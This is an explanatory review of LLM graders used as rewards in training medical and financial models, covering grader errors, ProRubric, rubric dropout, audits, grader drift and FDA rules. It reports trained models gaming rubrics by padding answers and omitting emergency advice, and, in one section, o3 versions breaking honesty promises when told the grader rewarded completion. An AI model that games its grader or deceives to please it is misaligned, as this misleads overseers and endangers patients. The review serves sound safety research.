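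- Imprecise matches (29.4%). A criterion requires advice to call a doctor now. The reply advises calling if the fever lasts until morning, and the grader passes it because both are about calling a doctor.

The partial matches occurred even though the grading instructions were to fail a criterion if any part was missing. The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A developer could therefore look for these errors in a small sample before training begins.

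### When the rubric is the problem

A better grader applies the rubric more accurately, but it cannot enforce a requirement that the rubric leaves out. To test for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model with those from the model trained on medical questions using the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

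| Quality, rated without a rubric (1–7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors and other unwanted content. Someone writing a rubric can list ten facts that belong in an answer about fever, but not every false or distracting statement that a model might add. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 during training, and the number of incorrect claims rose too. The share of rubric weight earned for safety disclaimers rose from 26% to 60%, the largest increase of any category, yet the safety rating fell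 slightly.

The panel that judged the trained model's answers worse also consisted of language models. It had no rubric, and graders usually agree least with experts when they have none. Graders tend to prefer long answers, but these preferred the short ones, possibly because they were told to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors. Physicians did not compare the answers, so patients or doctors might value the added completeness more than the panel did.

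### How minor advice makes up for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the usual way of combining criteria, a weighted sum, causes much of the damage. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with this sum as the reward. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on general criteria that physicians had agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training.

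One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric had 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earned 10 points, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the person had already said, earned 8. Naming whiplash or muscle strain as a common cause earned 7. A reply could therefore omit the warning signs, losing 10 points, and earn 15 by restating that the pain followed the accident and naming whiplash as a common cause.

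Before any training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming an extra item from the rubric, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the change from harmless rewording. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test had almost no effect. The minor points are also easier to earn, since a small model can always mention hydration but may not recognize an emergency.

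After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

### Criteria that must all hold

The study's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and does nothing that a "failure clause" forbids, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. For the car accident, the groups cover recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that misses the emergency now loses 59 points and cannot regain them by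 mentioning whiplash.

The researchers compared this with other ways of combining the criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded all the answers.

| Training reward | Physicians' general criteria | Criteria for each conversation | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
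| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of it. But a single overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so grouping may not be essential. None of the better methods awards points for a criterion on its own.

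ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason is that the groups' scores are still added together, so in the car accident example, a reply that misses the emergency can earn the other 174 points, or 75% of the total. Good advice can also lose points when a group is strict. The emergency group in that example fails any reply that doesn't tell the person to avoid food and drink, even if it sends them straight to hospital. Grouping also requires the grader to confirm that every part of a long requirement is present, and partial matches were the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

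Two other changes helped more. Adding one criterion raised ProRubric's score on the physicians' criteria to 43.1. It required the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it tests nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Combining ProRubric with a moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model gave scores of 48.0 on the physicians' criteria and 30.5 on the others.

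Fine-tuning the same model to copy high-scoring answers, without a grader in the training loop, produced a still better score on the physicians' criteria, 66.3, and about the same results as ProRubric on the others. But the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a test of medical knowledge, while ProRubric's score hardly changed. For a developer mainly concerned with appropriate advice, this result is a serious argument against training with a grader in the loop at all.

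The size of the collapse depends heavily on which model grades the test. Training on the weighted sum lowered the score on the physicians' criteria by 28 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded it, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training grader. All three scored ProRubric above the weighted sum and below the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with HealthBench's physicians slightly less than they agreed with each other, with a macro F1 of 0.62 against 0.65.

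### Changing the criteria at every step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some of its criteria, usually 30% or 50%, at each training step. The grader scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well nearly every time.

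Without dropout, the researchers saw the same divergence as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored answers to HealthBench-Hard every 20 steps. Claude's score for the trained model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%.

Dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. It hardly changed the peak in medicine, which was 31.5%, so dropout seems mainly to slow the decline. A developer would have done about as well by stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak.

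The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. The largest gain, 3 points, came from a model with 4 billion parameters that scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without. A second run with the same dropout setting scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The science result is more convincing because the largest model improved much more, although that result too comes from a single run.

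Many criteria repeat one another, so leaving one out may not remove the incentive it creates. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which improved the average results further. But grouping by wording can miss repeated criteria. In a rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers, it separated two criteria that both required the answer to give a peak age of 2 to 3 years. Another criterion required the answer to use two synonyms for the injury at least twice each. Dropout applies that requirement less consistently, but a developer would do better to delete it.

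In medicine, random dropout could also remove an emergency criterion from up to half of the updates. Yang and colleagues suggest that some criteria could be exempt from dropout but did not test this.

They also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a model's answers differ. Its late average was 27.0%, lower than with no remedy. This was also a single run, but it suggests that concentrating the reward on fewer criteria may make them easier to exploit.

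### Knowing when to stop

If a model improves before it starts exploiting the grader, a developer could stop training at that point. The point is hard to find without using a panel of stronger models. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure, the self-internalization gap, that uses only the trained model.

The researchers show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculate how probable the model finds each answer with and without the rubric in view:

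gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The averages are per token, so longer answers don't count for more. The gap is normally negative, because the model assigns the answers a higher probability when it is given the rubric. As the model learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If training starts to teach it something else, the gap stops shrinking or widens again.

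The gap correlated strongly with the panel's scores in all four main runs (0.91 to 0.97) and always peaked within 100 steps of them. In the weak-grader medical run, both peaked at step 250. The training grader's score instead peaked at or near the end of every run.

The gap measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble answers written to satisfy the rubric. It is a useful warning and easy to compute, but it can't reveal a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of training, yet the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

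### Stronger graders, mixed graders and length

Using a stronger grader is the best-supported way to reduce false credits, though it costs more. It also did less harm to the overall quality of medical answers, which the panel judged without a rubric. Training against the weak grader lowered quality by about 2.3 points on the seven-point scale, more than twice as much as training against the strong one.

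There is less evidence for combining several graders. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier research on other kinds of reward, which found that combining graders reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three-model panel only for testing. Their weak and strong graders made the same kinds of error, so combining them might still pass many of the same bad answers.

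Another approach is to correct for length. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company explains that longer answers have more opportunities to meet rubric criteria and can raise a HealthBench score without making the answer more useful. It ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity to estimate the effect, and now adjusts HealthBench scores as follows:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

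GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher raw score than GPT-5, 64.2 against 63.1, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904. After adjustment for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. The penalty per 500 characters is 3.92 points for HealthBench Hard and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional.

The same adjustment would remove most of the gain from Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-grader medical run. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. With the adjustment, the scores would be about 20.8 and 22.2, a gain of 1.4 points instead of 9.6. OpenAI estimated the penalty from its own models, so it may be too harsh or too lenient for a small open model.

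OpenAI describes this as a correction to reported scores, not as a training reward. Penalizing length in training might not be enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed the score on the physicians' criteria. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment doesn't show that length is harmless.

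Long answers can still meet the physicians' criteria. For HealthBench Consensus, which uses those criteria, OpenAI's penalty is only 0.20 points per 500 characters, and GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 95.8 with answers averaging over 4,000 characters. The smaller model's collapse probably had more to do with what it added to its answers, or with how strictly DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded them, than with length alone.

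### Models that try to please the grader

In these experiments, a model could exploit its grader without representing that it was being graded, because training made high-scoring habits more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can also make a model act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

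Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. In a coding test, a late version broke an explicit promise to be honest 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

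The study did not involve medical or financial advice, and these figures come from unfinished versions of o3. But if a medical model learned the same tendency, it might give careful advice only when it predicted that a grader would reward it. A test with the same kind of grader would not reveal this.

### Small models, model judges and no test in finance

The models trained in the rubric experiments had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. A stronger model might need shortcuts less because it can meet the difficult criteria, or it might be better at finding shortcuts. Results were similar at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which is a reason not to assume that larger models avoid the problem, though this range is narrow.

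The reference was also nearly always another language model. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched medical experts with macro F1 scores of about 0.80 to 0.81, but on answers from older models, not the models trained in the study. The exploitation rates would be too low if the panel shared the training grader's blind spots, and too high if it was too strict. Physicians wrote the general criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but they did not grade the trained models' answers.

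No equivalent experiment appears to exist in finance. The nearest evidence is from the Fin-PRM study, in which accuracy on exam questions dropped late in training when a mathematics grader supplied the scores. The drop was easy to see because the questions had known answers. To detect a similar decline in valuations or investment memos, a developer would need bankers or analysts to mark new work throughout training.

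Financial rubrics could have the same weakness as the medical ones. BankerToolBench averages 150 criteria per task. If their average weight were 5 points, a critical criterion worth 10 points would account for only 1.3% of the reward. A model could lose those points by breaking the link between two sheets and recover them by adding labels and a sensitivity table. GAUGE's score caps are designed to prevent this, but Lu and colleagues did not test them in a training loop.

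## Where human experts stay in the loop

Experts cannot grade every answer in a training loop, but they can write the criteria, score a calibration set, decide cases that should not be left to the grader, audit samples during training, and judge the finished model. Each step catches some failures and misses others.

### Before training starts

Experts' time is best spent writing criteria, because one criterion applies to every answer to a question. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in exam scores when the graders had a rubric. Without one, scores rose and the graders disagreed more. Most of the rubrics' effect came from the official exam answers they contained, so the effect may be weaker for medical advice, which has no official answer.

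A heavily weighted criterion for the three-month fever rule protects against errors by a grading model that hasn't learned the rule. The model can still misread the criterion, and harmful suggestions that no criterion covers can still go unpenalized.

Before training, experts score a calibration set of answers (50 to 100 in Buckley and colleagues' protocol), and the developer compares the grader's scores with theirs. This can reveal misreadings, harshness and leniency in the grader. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could correct. Averaging repeated scores from the same grader made the scores more consistent but no more accurate.

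*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a grader on each criterion separately, because its agreement with experts can vary widely from one criterion to another. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and graders ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions.

The choice of experts matters too. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 items without seeing the graders' verdicts, and their kappa was only 0.47. All four graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, which a developer who calibrated only against the other clinician might not have noticed.

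A calibration set also misses errors that the model learns later.

### Sending uncertain cases to experts

Routing means letting the grader decide the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to a human. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain grader first searches the web for evidence and grades the answer again. If it is still uncertain, it abstains and flags the case for human review.

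The amount of expert work that routing saves depends on how well the first grader's confidence tracks its accuracy. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested routing with a stronger language model, Opus, in the expert's place. On one benchmark, a good first grader sent 10% of the items to Opus and reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone, at 15% of the cost. On another, it sent 60% and was still two points less accurate than Opus alone. A weak first grader had to send 80% of the items in the first benchmark to come within a point of Opus's accuracy.

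Asking human experts to mark even 10% of the answers may be too much. If a model writes eight answers to each of 1,000 medical questions, experts would have to mark 800 of the 8,000 answers before the next update, which would take about 67 hours at five minutes each. A developer could instead leave these uncertain answers out of the update, but the model would then learn less from the hardest cases.

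Routing also misses mistakes that a grader makes confidently. This is a serious weakness, since the graders whose grades were closest to physicians' in Philipp and colleagues' study never abstained. Disagreement between two graders can be another warning sign, but graders that make the same mistake will agree.

### Auditing approvals during training

A random audit does not depend on the grader's confidence. Experts review a random sample of the answers that the grader approved and count the false passes. If the true share of false passes is p, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

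(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If experts check 300 approvals and find no false passes, they can be 95% confident that the false-pass rate is below about 1%. If they find one, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

If an expert takes five minutes to review each answer, reviewing 300 answers containing medical advice would take 25 hours. Grading a financial model took 2.5 hours in the FrontierFinance study, so grading 300 would take 750 hours. Repeating that at ten training checkpoints would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person.

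An audit that finds no false passes gives limited reassurance, because false passes can become more common as training continues. Suppose 0.2% of approved answers contain a phrase that fools the grader. An audit of 300 approved answers has a 55% chance of missing it. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.5, it will appear in about 10% of approved answers ten rounds later. An audit of only 30 would have a 96% chance of finding it at that point. Frequent small audits can therefore be more useful than a single large one, provided the developer keeps earlier versions of the model to return to.

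Experts who audit a sample of the grades can catch bad answers that every available grader would pass, as long as they recognize the error. They should judge whether each answer is acceptable as well as whether it meets the rubric, or they will miss problems the rubric doesn't cover. The sample should include rejected answers too, so that the experts can find good answers the grader wrongly rejected.

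### Sampling high-risk cases more heavily

Suppose 10% of approved replies concern possible emergencies and the rest are routine. A random sample of 300 approved replies would include only about 30 that concern possible emergencies. The table shows the upper bounds on the false-pass rate if experts find no false passes.

| Sample | Emergencies reviewed | Bound for emergencies | Routine replies reviewed | Bound for routine replies | Overall bound |
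|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 10% | 270 | 1.1% | 1% |
| Weighted towards emergencies | 200 | 1.5% | 100 | 3% | 2.7% |

The weighted sample gives much better protection where an error could kill someone, but a looser bound overall. That seems a good tradeoff for medical advice.

Sampling emergencies more heavily than routine replies also requires a correction when experts find errors. If they found six false passes among the 200 emergencies and none among the 100 routine replies, the raw rate would be 2%. But emergencies make up 10% of approvals, so the estimate for all approvals would be 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.3%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that such estimates are valid because cases are sampled randomly within each group and each group is weighted by its real size. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the developer must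 know each case's chance of selection and that the human labels must be valid.

The extra reviews help only if the developer can also recognize high-risk cases in advance. Fever is urgent in a ten-week-old, but if a language model sorts the messages and rates that case as routine, experts will be less likely to review it. Sorting by simple facts such as age, drug names and symptoms may be safer than relying on the grader's assessment of risk.

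The grader's scores can also reduce the number of reviews needed to estimate an average score. Kim's method uses the grader's score for every answer and corrects it with experts' scores for a random subset. Rearranged, the formula is:

expert reviews needed = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n − R²)

If an evaluation would need 200 expert reviews without a grader, 65 are enough when a grader scores 2,000 answers and its scores predict 70% of the variation in experts' scores (R² = 0.70). In Kim's examples, having experts review more answers of the kinds that the grader predicts poorly saved at most another 12.9%.

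This saving may not extend to the search for false passes. If the grader gave every approved answer the same verdict, that verdict cannot predict which approvals are wrong, so R² is 0 and the formula gives the full n. A confidence score might help, but only if the grader is less confident about its false passes than about its correct ones.

### Why one validation is not enough

A grader that stays the same can still come to agree less with humans because the cases it grades have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". Training changes the cases by design, which is why the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment became less reliable even though it had not changed.

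The grader may also change if a developer upgrades it or a provider updates it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models as graders of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and switching to it changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. The newer version could still describe each proposal's defects but no longer scored proposals differently because of them.

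In a GRPO loop, leniency like Qwen's would matter less than a change in how the grader ranks the answers or a collapse like Mistral's. A change in ranking would reward different behavior, and a collapse would leave most groups with tied scores. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version of the grader with about 200 grading calls before using it. Depending on the result, the developer would recalibrate the scores, grade everything again, or reject the new version.

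The simplest precaution is to freeze the grader, including its instructions and settings. This may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers. During the essay study, a provider restricted access to one version, and an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts the researchers examined. Freezing also doesn't stop reward hacking, because a frozen grader keeps the same weaknesses throughout training.

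*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, to detect changes in a grader. Because the answers and labels stay the same, only a change in the grader can shift its scores on them. In tests on general text, the method detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini versions in all 60 runs. However, fixed answers cannot reveal a new trick the trained model has learned, so developers also need fresh answers at each checkpoint to monitor the model.

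Each repeated check adds another chance of error. Across ten independent audits, the chance that at least one 95% bound is too low can reach 40%. When Li repeatedly applied a common test to data with no drift, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of cases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that remains valid however often the results are checked. In simulations, it remained valid even when all the graders failed together on about 8% of cases, because its validity depends on the random human audits.

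At least one team has used repeated audits, though outside medicine and finance. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes weekly human reviews of about 300 texts that explain recommendations to users. The sample covers texts that the grader accepted, sent for revision or dropped, with extra weight on newer items. During a large online test, the grader stayed within the range of human disagreement every week. This is encouraging, but the system did not use the grader to train a model.

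For release decisions, a developer should use a separate grader that was not used in training, preferably one from another model family. This grader should not be used to choose the checkpoint either, because picking the highest-scoring version is a mild form of optimization against the grader. It also should not see the training scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that earlier scores compromise a model grader's independence.

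### Judging the final model blind

Seeing a score first also influences people's judgment. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labeled themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when measured against the majority label from workers who had no help, and 0.79 when measured against workers who had reviewed its suggestions. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster.

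Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

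*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which training in AI did not prevent physicians from being misled by incorrect recommendations. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Physicians whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored an adjusted 14 percentage points lower than those whose recommendations were error-free.

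*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no such effect. Researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had not. Doctors who examine the patient have independent information, whereas someone reviewing a grade may have only the answer and the grader's explanation.

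None of these studies tested experts checking a grader's verdict, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, so the effect could be large for spreadsheets. The review also reports that explanations do not reliably help. Experts should record their own verdict before they see the grader's.

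Blind review by experts can lead to a different conclusion than model grading. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and model graders compared the same pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. They generally agreed on the best system but ranked the others differently. A jury of model graders had an average correlation with the specialists of about zero (−0.067).

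A blind review of the final model by human experts can reveal problems that the rubric and all the graders missed. It can miss rare dangers if the sample is small, as well as mistakes the experts would make. It also comes after the developer has paid for the training, which may create pressure to release the model despite any problems found.

### Two proposed frameworks

MedJUDGE, which Li and colleagues proposed in their review of 49 studies, adjusts the amount of oversight to the clinical risk.

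| Tier | Use of the grader | Expert panel | Monitoring | Maximum error for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (low) | Research and education | One site | Fixed versions | 30% |
| B (moderate) | Indirect effect on care, with mandatory human verification | Specialists from several sites | Recalibration every quarter | 10% |
| C (high) | Direct effect on care, such as triage | Subspecialists from several institutions, with replication | Continuous, with fixed test cases | 5% |

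The framework recommends adding experts to the panel until each new one changes the agreement statistic by less than about 0.05. It calls for an alert when results on the fixed test cases change by more than 5%, and a formal review when humans override more than 15% of verdicts. The chance of at least one error rises with each added grader. If three graders check a document in turn and each is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be wrong 39% of the time.

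Li and colleagues describe MedJUDGE as a conceptual framework whose requirements still need testing. Some of its numbers are poorly supported. The 30% limit, for example, comes from subtracting a HealthBench macro F1 of 0.73 from 1 and mistaking the result for the rate of disagreement between physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of examples.

The tier definitions do not make clear which tier a training grader belongs in. Its judgments never reach a patient, which suggests tier A, but they are used to train a model that might give patients advice. Choosing the tier by the trained model's intended use would be safer.

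In finance, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, argue that institutions should validate the whole system, including its data, tools and procedures for involving a person. They recommend fixed grader versions, several different graders, and calibration against human-scored answers. When graders disagree strongly, experts should review the case instead of having software average the scores. They also suggest rotating graders and adding human spot checks to keep a system from learning one grader's preferences. Institutions should run new tests when the model, instructions or data source changes.

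This position paper draws on its authors' experience validating AI at financial institutions, but it reports no experiment on whether these controls work. Neither framework establishes what the law requires of a developer.

### The case for lighter review

When a model grader agrees closely with experts, more human review may add cost without improving the grades. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, for example, the grader matched the physicians' majority verdicts better than individual physicians matched their colleagues'. Replacing that grader's verdict with one physician's could make the grades worse, and the physician's time might be better spent improving the rubric.

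This is a good argument for finished answers like the ones in the test. But those answers came from a single model that had not trained against the grader, and the researchers did not validate the grader on the benchmark's standardized scenarios. After reviewing 134 studies, Li and colleagues conclude that graders should complement experts rather than replace them.

A grader that agrees closely with experts before training can still be exploited during training. Even the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment kept giving some false credit as training went on. A developer with such a grader could reasonably have experts review fewer answers at each checkpoint, but they should still review some at every checkpoint.

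## What health regulators expect

No health regulator appears to have issued rules specifically for language models that grade other models. Regulators oversee the product that reaches patients, so what they expect of a grader depends on how the company uses it. A company might use a grader to supply training rewards, produce evidence that the product works, help decide whether to release an update, or monitor the product after release.

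The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and drugs, has published some of the most detailed expectations. Its guidance is not binding, so a company can take a different approach that satisfies the law.

### Which products are medical devices

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated January 29, 2026, explains an exception for some software that advises health professionals. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

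- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing or replacing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

US law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. That exclusion doesn't cover an assistant that tells parents whether a feverish baby needs urgent care. The FDA states that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition, though the agency chooses not to enforce device requirements for some lower-risk products.

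Selling the assistant to triage nurses instead might not change this. The FDA considers professionals making urgent decisions unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning, and more likely to over-rely on it under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist center.

Less urgent advice can fall outside the FDA's oversight. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain if a clinician reviews the recommendation, but it does intend to regulate similar software for acute back pain after an injury. It also continues its policy of not regulating low-risk general wellness products, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*.

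The FDA may have no precedent yet for how to treat a product trained against a grader. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### Retraining under an agreed plan

The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Retraining doesn't fit this approach well. Since 2022, US law has therefore let companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

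The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is dated August 2025, but the questions below come from the December 2024 version. A summary of the August version by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same main elements, including retraining practices, separate test data and a process for setting the reference standard.

The company tests the device against a reference standard, which is the best available account of each patient's true condition. If clinicians set the standard, the FDA asks how many took part, what their qualifications were, what information they saw and how the company resolved their disagreements. It also asks how uncertain the standard is.

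The FDA guidance does not mention graders by name, but two more of its questions apply directly to them. The FDA asks whether any method for determining the reference standard will be automated, and whether errors in an imperfect standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them.

The second question matters because shared errors can make a dangerous product look safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test cases are emergencies. A triage assistant recognizes 80 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80%. The grader that sets the reference standard also recognizes 80, and neither mistakes a routine case for an emergency.

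| Emergencies missed by both | Emergencies in the grader's standard | Of these, recognized by the assistant | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| 16 (correlated errors) | 80 | 76 | 95% |

The assistant misses 20 emergencies in both rows. If the company required 90%, the assistant would pass in the second row only because the grader had missed most of the same cases. A reference standard set independently by clinicians would be less likely to share the assistant's errors.

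The FDA also recommends that test data be independent of the training data, generally come from different sites, and be inaccessible to the people developing the model. If a company plans to reuse a test set, the FDA asks how the company will prevent its developers from learning too much about the cases and results. In a training loop, this means neither the test cases nor their results should influence the rewards or the choice of checkpoint.

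The company should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. It should also commit to recording any failure to meet its requirements and withholding the change if it cannot resolve the failure. A drop in emergency detection would be unacceptable even if the average reward rose.

Changes made under a plan must stay within the device's intended use, and generally within the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorized it. If an assistant is authorized only for adults, the company would probably need a new submission to extend its use to newborns, however well the retrained model performed.

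The company must also follow the methods in its plan. If the plan names a particular grader and rubric, replacing either could depart from the plan. According to the FDA, significant changes made outside a plan's methods will likely require a new submission. A provider's unannounced update to the grader could therefore create a regulatory problem as well as a technical one.

### Drafts and open questions

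The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It covers the whole life of a device and, according to an FDA bulletin, is meant to recommend what documentation companies should submit. Its recommendations on test data and reference standards are similar to those for change control plans. The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when the head of the FDA's device center said a final version was planned, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA had put it on its lower-priority guidance list for fiscal 2026.

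The agency also discussed graders at a 2024 public meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee on generative AI devices. According to the FDA's summary, a speaker, Dr. Badano, described three ways to evaluate such devices: benchmarks, expert evaluation and model-based evaluation, which uses automated tools. He warned that benchmarks risk overfitting to particular data and that expert evaluation is subjective and takes a lot of resources. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) argues that experts can still catch subtle clinical cues that automated measures struggle to capture.

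On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. It contains 26 questions, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" loosely modelled on how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The law firm WSGR describes this as benchmark testing followed by clinical confirmation before release, with monitoring afterwards. A grader could score the benchmark answers, but clinical confirmation would still be needed.

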